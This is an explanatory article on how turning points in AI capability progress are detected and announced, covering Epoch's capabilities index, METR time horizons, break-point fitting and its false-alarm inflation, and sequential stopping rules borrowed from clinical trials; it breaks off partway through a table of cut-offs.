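# Announcing a turning point in AI progress: sequential evidence and false-alarm rates

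## What it means to announce a turning point in AI progress

A turning point in AI progress is a lasting change in how fast AI systems improve, or the crossing of a capability level stated beforehand. To announce one is to claim, based on the test results so far, that it has already happened. An announcement differs from a forecast, which concerns the future, although the same document often contains both.

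Anyone announcing a turning point needs a baseline, the earlier trend that progress has supposedly left. Evidence of a departure comes in slowly because AI companies release their leading models weeks or months apart. Testing each model then takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Every score also carries some error, so for a while after a real change, the results fit both the old trend and a new one. During that time, observers have to choose between announcing a change and waiting for more results.

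### Kinds of turning point

In a one-off jump, a single model lands well above the baseline, and later models improve at the old pace from that higher level. In a lasting change of slope, the gap between new models and the baseline keeps widening. A slowdown is a downward change of slope. Models can cross a stated level without any change of slope, since steady progress eventually reaches it.

Strictly, a jump counts as a turning point only if it carries capability past a stated level. Jumps matter here because they are easy to mistake for a change of slope. If an index normally rises 15 points a year, a jump of 7.5 points gives today's best model the same score as a doubling of pace that began six months ago. A year later, the jump still puts the index 7.5 points above the old trend, while the doubled pace puts it 22.5 points above.

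Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, raised this problem in practice. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that the model appeared to show six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, either of which would make it a jump. By November there were more models to plot, and METR argued that a jump alone could not account for them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points quite well. METR's headline figure was roughly 2, so the size of the claimed speed-up depends on which shape is fitted.

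So far, most claims about slowdowns are forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

Stated levels are hard to word well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a level called Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, a company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The meaning is clear enough, but no test gives a score for it. A level such as "completes ten-hour programming tasks half the time" can be tested, but the result may depend on which tasks the test includes.

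### Three dates and two errors

Every announcement involves the date the change happened, the date the data could first have shown it, and the date somebody announced it. These dates can be far apart. Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI test results, dates one speed-up to April 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reported a break in the same month, but it came out in December 2025. It also showed that a straight line drawn through the results available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results.

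Detection delay is the time from the turning point to its announcement, which was 20 months in that paper. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because the models that would reveal the change do not exist yet. The rest comes from testing, analysis and caution. The split also depends on who is looking, because a company can test a model internally well before outsiders get access to it, so it could see a change first.

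An announcer can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an announcement of a turning point that has not happened. A late call is a correct announcement that comes too late for people to make good use of it.

With a fixed set of data, a stricter rule for announcing a turning point produces fewer false alarms but more late announcements. Suppose a forecaster has results from four new models. Each model has a 50% chance of landing above the old trend line if the pace of progress has not changed, and a 90% chance if the pace has doubled. The results are independent, and the forecaster can choose between two rules.

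| Announce a speed-up if | Chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of saying nothing when the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| at least three of the four models land above the line | 31% | 5% |
| all four models land above the line | 6% | 34% |

The strict and loose rules differ only when exactly three models are above the line, where the loose rule announces a turning point and the strict rule doesn't. This result can occur whether or not there has been a turning point, so the strict rule avoids some false alarms but also misses some real turning points. Rewording the rule can't remove this trade-off, because the four results contain no further information.

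More data helps. With eight models and a rule that requires at least seven above the line, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 4% and the chance of missing a real turning point falls to 19%, both lower than under the strict rule with four models. But the forecaster has to wait for four more releases, which delays any announcement.

Ho and colleagues found the same tradeoff in simulated data. Under moderate noise, their procedure flagged a doubling of pace within two to three months. It also flagged a speed-up in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none. They therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to identify possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

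### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. A single benchmark is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so it can only distinguish between the models in the middle. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI, into one scale.

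The scale holds models and benchmarks together. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ in the same units, and a slope $\alpha_b$ that sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

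Abilities and difficulties have to be inferred from overlaps between tests. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, their scores show how far apart the two models are. If the middling model has also taken a hard test, its score there shows how hard that test is. A new model that has taken only the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as the old one, though they share no test. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

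The equation would fit equally well if the whole scale were shifted or stretched, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so if scores rise in a straight line over time, that is a finding about the models.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals between scores. "The pace has doubled" means that points per year have doubled on this scale. A different curve than the one above could space the same models differently.

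The index also reduces ability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark, and that several did worse on one that involves images. The mix of benchmarks can therefore affect whether a company seems to be speeding up. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal tests and unreleased models. Mythos Preview was well above trend on the AECI, but Todd cites outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. Those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they are weak evidence that the two indexes really disagree.

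### The time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, has more natural units. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. A later version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks there is no valid measurement and an expert's value stands in, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI then attempts every task, normally six times. Finally METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results, with the human time $t$ on a logarithmic axis:

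$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two fitted parameters. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. On a graph, this is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model's curve passes through 80% at 15 minutes and 50% at one hour, its time horizon is one hour, and its horizon at the stricter 80% standard is 15 minutes.

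The horizon describes how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon comes from the fitted curve, so results at one task length affect the estimate at another. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

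On this measure, pace is the doubling time of the longest horizon. It corresponds roughly to points per year on the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from their capability score to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation, so a given gain in score goes with multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor.

Changing the tasks can change the apparent pace of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR moved from 170 tasks to 228. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Estimates of individual models' horizons are even less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and it calls measurements above 16 hours on that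 set of tasks unreliable.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results therefore support a claim about the pace of progress better than a claim that a model has crossed the ten-hour mark.

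A model's time horizon is not an entirely firm measure of progress, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. In the lower range, a modest improvement in ability can raise the horizon sharply.

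In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

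Benchmarks may greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in the workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons at 80% success with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived them from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, anyone who announces that AI can now do week-long tasks should specify which tasks they mean.

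### Who makes the announcements, and what follows

Research groups such as Epoch AI work mainly from published scores, which anyone can check. Individual forecasters use mostly the same material and add their own judgment. Within about a month of the Mythos Preview announcement, Todd decided it was "too early to tell" and listed what to watch next, including whether the next one or two big releases also landed above trend. Companies have the most data and the most at stake. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

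Evaluators such as METR fall somewhere in between, since they sometimes see a company's internal evidence, but on the company's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have the conclusion but not the evidence they would need to rework it.

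METR published its report on November 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized its central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

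According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's time-horizon chart had already helped spur advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A false alarm may push companies and governments into burdensome measures and make the next warning easier to ignore. But if the pace really has changed, each month of delay in announcing it leaves less time to prepare, and if the pace has doubled, AI progresses as much in that month as it previously did in two.

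## Finding a change of pace in past data

Researchers usually look for a turning point after the fact, by testing whether a finished set of scores fits one straight line or a line that bends somewhere. The main published evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes from analyses of this kind. Researchers using this method don't have to decide when to stop and announce a change. But they use the same scores to choose the break date and to test for the break, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

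### Fitting a line with one bend

Analysts plot the best score so far against time, then fit a line that may change slope once, with no gap at the join:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the break date. The last term is zero before $\tau$, so the score rises by $b$ points a year until then and by $b+c$ points a year afterwards. The slope ratio is $(b+c)/b$.

Nobody knows $\tau$ beforehand, so the analyst tries many candidate dates. For each one, a least-squares fit finds the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line. The analyst keeps the date with the smallest sum. Suppose the best scores in years 0 to 6 are 101, 106, 116, 125, 140, 152 and 170.

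| Line | Points a year before | Points a year after | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 11.5 | 11.5 | 96.0 |
| bend in year 2 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| bend in year 3 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 11.8 |
| bend in year 4 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 29.9 |

A bend in year 3 fits best and implies a slope ratio of 1.8. The ratio would be 2.1 if the bend were a year earlier and 1.7 if it were a year later, so an error in the date causes an error in the estimated speed-up.

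A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c$ to zero makes it straight again. Analysts therefore charge it for its extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

RSS is the sum of squared gaps, $n$ is the number of results and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the break date. A lower BIC is better. In the example, it falls from 22.2 for the straight line to 11.5 for the bent line, so the better fit justifies the two extra parameters. A related measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds 2 per parameter instead of $\ln n$, so it penalizes extra parameters less than BIC does when there are eight or more results.

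### The break in April 2024

In late 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to its capabilities index, using data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. To reach back that far, Epoch accepted older models with as few as three benchmark scores instead of the usual four. It kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period.

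The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. The bend lowered the first term of the BIC by about 9 points and the two extra parameters added 5.7, for a net improvement of 3.4. Epoch AI converted this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. That would bring someone who began at even odds to 85% confidence in a break, and someone who began at four to one against to 59%.

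To check how firm the estimates were, the analysts randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of these samples. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. So even if there was a break, these scores narrow its date only to a 17-month range.

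METR's time horizon showed a similar pattern, and progress was 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI noted that the speed-up roughly coincided with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The data included a model released on 17 December 2025, so the analysis appeared at least 20 months after the estimated break in the index and at least 14 months after the one in the time horizon. Some of that delay comes from the method, which can't place a break in the latest tenth of the data.

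### Why searching for the date inflates the evidence

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if nothing has changed. Suppose progress has been steady and an analyst tests for a break on a single date chosen in advance, such as the launch of the first reasoning model. If the analyst reports a break whenever the p-value is below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. An analyst who tests every date and reports the one with the strongest evidence is more likely to raise a false alarm, because any of the dates could look unusual by chance. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

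Neighbouring break dates give almost the same line, so testing 5,000 candidates is equivalent to running only a handful of unrelated tests, but the correction is still large. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated stricter cut-offs in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993). In a standard case, where one coefficient may change at any point in the middle 70% of the data, the 5% cut-off for the test statistic rises from 3.84 to nearly 9.

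Those cut-offs don't carry over exactly to a trend that bends without a jump. For that case, a bound that goes back to the statistician Harold Hotelling gives a rough answer. With 17 evenly spaced results, independent errors and a search over the middle 80% of the period, it comes to

$$p_{\text{search}} \le p + 1.21\,(1-q)^{6.5}$$

where $p$ is the ordinary p-value at the best date and $q$ is the share of the straight line's squared gaps that the bend removes. An ordinary p-value of 5% corresponds to $q = 0.25$, and the true false-alarm rate could then be as high as 24%.

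Epoch AI's published figures imply that adding the bend reduced the sum of the squared gaps by about 42%. If the analysts had named April 2024 in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.7%. Allowing for the search raises it about sixfold, to roughly 4%. That is still some evidence for a break, but errors shared by successive models would weaken it further.

The BIC only partly solves this problem. It penalizes the break date as one more parameter, but under the same assumptions, an analyst who picks the line with the lower BIC could still find a bend in up to 17% of steady histories. Resampling the data doesn't solve it either. If the original 17 scores bend by chance, most of the resampled sets will too, so the 80% figure measures how much the result depends on particular models, not how often the method raises false alarms.

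All of this assumes that the analyst searches the data once. Someone who repeats the search after every new model gets many more chances to find a break by luck.

### Comparing curves by what they predict

The 2025 analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. A curve that steepens gradually would also fit better than a straight line, but it would give no particular date to announce. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed this problem with more curves and a different test.

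The study fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | may jump and change slope |
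| Piecewise line | straight, or with a break, chosen by BIC | changes at a date |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | rises steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | rises, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | becomes infinite at a finite date |

The analysis uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line already means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. An exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

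The analysts compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which tests each curve on results that were not used to fit it. For the capabilities index, they fitted all eight curves to the scores available in June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later scores. Then they added the next result to the fitting data and repeated the process. A curve that is too flexible tends to fit the noise in the early data and miss later results, so it does worse on this test without any explicit penalty for extra parameters. The analysts computed errors at several distances into the future but chose six months as the main one in advance, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable answer afterwards.

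On three of the four measures, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

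WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Epoch AI suggested that the format might be responsible, because recent training has not targeted tasks where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The lack of a visible speed-up is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

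The study has no formal significance test. To judge which curves were close to the best, the analysts dropped one observation at a time, or a block covering a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether another curve then came first. A curve counted among the best if it came first in at least 5% of these variations. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate. It shows when a ranking depends on one model, but it doesn't give the probability of finding an acceleration when progress was actually steady.

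The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so a forecaster starting in June 2024 had no second group of models to fit a line to. The analysts included the split because they knew what had happened next. It describes the past well, but that does not mean someone could have used it to call the change in mid-2024.

The split may explain an oddity in the earlier analysis, which put the break five months before o1-preview. Suppose progress jumps by $J$ points on date $T$ and the slope also rises by $c$ points a year. A bent line has no room for a jump, so it bends where the old and new lines would meet, at

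$$\tau = T - \frac{J}{c}$$

With a slope increase of about 7 points a year, a 3-point jump is enough to move the apparent break from September back to April. The estimated break date can therefore come well before the event that caused the change.

### How few models carry the trend

The 2025 analysis covered 149 models but used only 17 in the fit. Just six of those came before the estimated break: Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The slower period in the fit depends entirely on those six models' scores.

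The scores that Epoch AI published did not rise at a steady rate before the supposed break. The record rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than after the break. Over the next eleven and a half months it rose by less than one point. A straight line through both periods gives the slow average of about 8 points a year. The same scores also fit a different history, in which progress was fast until GPT-4, stalled for a year and then resumed at its old pace.

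The early scores are too uncertain to settle which history is right. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the last record holder in the series, runs from 152 to 158. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change much without the pre-2023 models. But removing those models leaves hardly any record-setting models before the break, and the slow period is then mostly the quiet year after GPT-4.

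The time-horizon series has the same weakness. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 previously measured models (METR, 2026). Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

METR runs each model on the same task several times, but the results are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. A sixth attempt at a task mostly repeats the results of the first five, so thousands of recorded runs contain much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

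### Records and release dates

Keeping only record-setting models makes sense if the question is how capable the best AI is, but it also changes the errors. A model with a lucky score can become the record holder, while an equally good model with an unlucky score is dropped from the fit. Suppose five equally able models come out together, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will overstate the models' ability by 2.3 points on average, or by 3.1 points if there are ten models. Testing more models can therefore raise the record slightly even if ability hasn't increased. The effect is small compared with a gain of 15 points a year, but it matters to anyone who wants to announce a change based on one or two new records.

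Records also make stalls hard to see. Nobody sets a record during a stall, so the fit has no points for that period. Epoch AI's 17 records include one from 2023, six from 2024 and six from 2025. An ordinary least-squares fit gives each record the same weight, so years with many records influence it far more than years with few.

Release dates are a poor guide to the timing of progress. A company that splits one large improvement into three releases creates three data points instead of one. In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways. The first used record-setting models. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigned each day the best score available on that day. The fourth drew a straight line between one record and the next so that frequent releases would no longer look like faster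 progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

This is good evidence that the 2024 speed-up doesn't come just from more frequent releases. It can't correct for long delays between finishing a model and releasing it, or for scores nobody has measured. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure some models late and skip others. A missing model has little effect on a four-year trend, but near the end of the series it can be one of only two or three results that could show a new change.

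### Ceilings

Ho and colleagues point out that models pass quickly through the middle range of scores, where a benchmark can distinguish between them. Combining many benchmarks postpones the problem, but measurements of the newest models always depend on the few tests that are still hard.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the task set contained few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses.

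The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. That range covers almost 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2023. The model was only slightly ahead of its predecessor if its true horizon was near the bottom of the interval, but more than a year ahead of the trend if it was near the top, so a single result like this can't distinguish a speed-up from steady progress.

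METR responded by adding harder tasks. In the title of their 20 November 2026 update on publicly available models, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks provide some room to measure stronger models. But if models up to one date are tested on the old tasks and later models on the new ones, a difference between the tasks can look like a change in the pace of progress. The safest check is to run a good number of older models on the new tasks as well, which becomes difficult as companies withdraw those models.

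Longer tasks may also not get harder for AI in the way that shorter ones did. Nguyen and Fithian argued in October, before the update came out, that there is no reason to expect the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI to stay the same beyond the range already tested. If difficulty levels off for very long tasks, a small gain in ability would produce a huge jump in the time horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could appear to stall while models kept improving.

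### What the tests leave out

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's April 2026 study mainly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have worked hard to improve their models in these areas. Epoch AI therefore warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

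The three measures are therefore not independent. They rate many of the same models on related skills, and a training method that improves performance on checkable problems will raise all three together. Their agreement is good evidence that something changed in the models of 2024, since a fault in any one benchmark is unlikely to explain it. It is much weaker evidence about how widely the change applied. WeirdML's tasks also involve programming, yet it showed no speed-up, so the conditions of a test may matter as much as its subject.

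In its November update, METR tried to cover more of the missing kinds of work by including tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and also had them score philosophical arguments, a task on which they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary describes the central question as how far progress on tasks that can be checked automatically carries over to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

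These results don't yet show that judgment is improving more slowly than coding, because showing that would require comparable scores from models released at different times. For now, the claim that the pace of progress has doubled is well supported only for tasks that computers can mark.

### Scales with no natural unit

Whether a graph bends depends on the scale of its vertical axis. If a time horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and eight, its graph curves sharply upward on a linear scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both graphs are correct, but an increase from four hours to eight counts as four times as much progress as an increase from one hour to two on the linear scale, and as the same amount on the logarithmic scale.

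Replacing a score $y$ with a new score $g(y)$ multiplies the slope at each point by $g'(y)$, the local stretch of the new scale. If $g$ is always increasing, the models keep their ranks. The break in Epoch AI's index would vanish if each point above the April 2024 level counted as 0.54 of a point below it. We can't rule this out from the models' ranking, and nothing outside the benchmarks confirms that ten points at the top represent the same gain as ten points lower down.

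Time horizons were meant to avoid this problem by using human working time. To test whether they do, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. METR's equation assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that assumption with a flexible rising curve $f$, shared by all models:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

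Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that model $j$ completes a task of length $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. A more complex version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks. The researchers split the task families into five parts, fitted each version on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. On average, both versions predicted better than a straight-line baseline on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the revised horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

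The nearly flat stretch of $f$ between 2 and 30 minutes matters for the supposed break in October 2024. In the figures that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes. The leading models therefore spent the 19 months before the estimated break in the range where minutes are least reliable as a measure of ability. Refitting the break with corrected horizons could raise or lower the 40% figure.

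When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability $\alpha_j$ instead of horizons, after a simple rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its exponential growth, which plays no part in the fitting because the equation contains no release dates. But a graph of ability has no natural unit either, so reading METR's graph this way loses the advantage that human time was supposed to provide.

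The human times could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14% and that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changed, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope. But an error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. For example, if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, who finished them faster, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

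When two groups of models cover the same range of scores, stretching the scale affects both slopes equally, so it can't by itself explain a difference in their rates of improvement. Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap in this way. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, which does not use extended reasoning, scored 145 in September 2025. A difference between these two groups is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact of the scale than a bend at a particular date, although the overlap contains few models, and the companies that built them had different resources.

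## Testing a claim while results keep arriving

Forecasters who follow AI progress usually retest the data whenever new scores come out. Statisticians have several stopping rules that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level.

An invented example shows how these rules work. A capability index gains an average of 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year, at its baseline pace, and 7.5 points a quarter if the pace has doubled. Quarterly gains follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster starts monitoring and sees gains of 7, 7, 8, 9 and 8 points in the first five quarters. For now, suppose that the quarters are independent and that the forecaster knows the baseline exactly and decided to test for a doubling before seeing any results.

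### Repeated looks

A conventional test compares the total gain so far with the total that the baseline predicts. If $S_n$ is the total gain after $n$ quarters, the test statistic is

$$z_n = \frac{S_n - 3.75\,n}{3\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the excess over the baseline, and the denominator is the typical size of an excess arising by chance. If nothing has changed, $z_n$ has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645 in any given quarter. In the example, $z_n$ is 1.08, 1.53 and 2.07 in the first three quarters, so a forecaster who applies the 5% test every quarter announces a speed-up in quarter 3.

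The false-alarm rate of this procedure is higher than 5%. The forecaster would also have announced a speed-up after a high value in quarter 1 or 2, and would have kept looking after a low value in quarter 3. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave these rates for a 5% test that can flag a difference in either direction:

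| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five years of quarterly updates amount to 20 looks at the data. If each look uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than the 64% that 20 independent tests would give, because each look reuses the data from all the earlier ones. But that chance rises with every look, and someone who looks forever is certain to raise a false alarm.

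Yet the practice is common. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

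### Dividing the error budget

One remedy is to spread the allowed 5% false-alarm rate across the planned looks. Pocock's version uses the same stricter significance level at every look, which is 1.58% for five looks and 0.75% for 20. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, the difference in response rates was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

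Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes later. With $K$ evenly spaced looks, the cut-off at look $k$ is a constant times $\sqrt{K/k}$. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) lists both sets of cut-offs for a one-sided 5% test with five looks. The table applies them to the invented index.

| Quarter | Test statistic | Uncorrected cut-off | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
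|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
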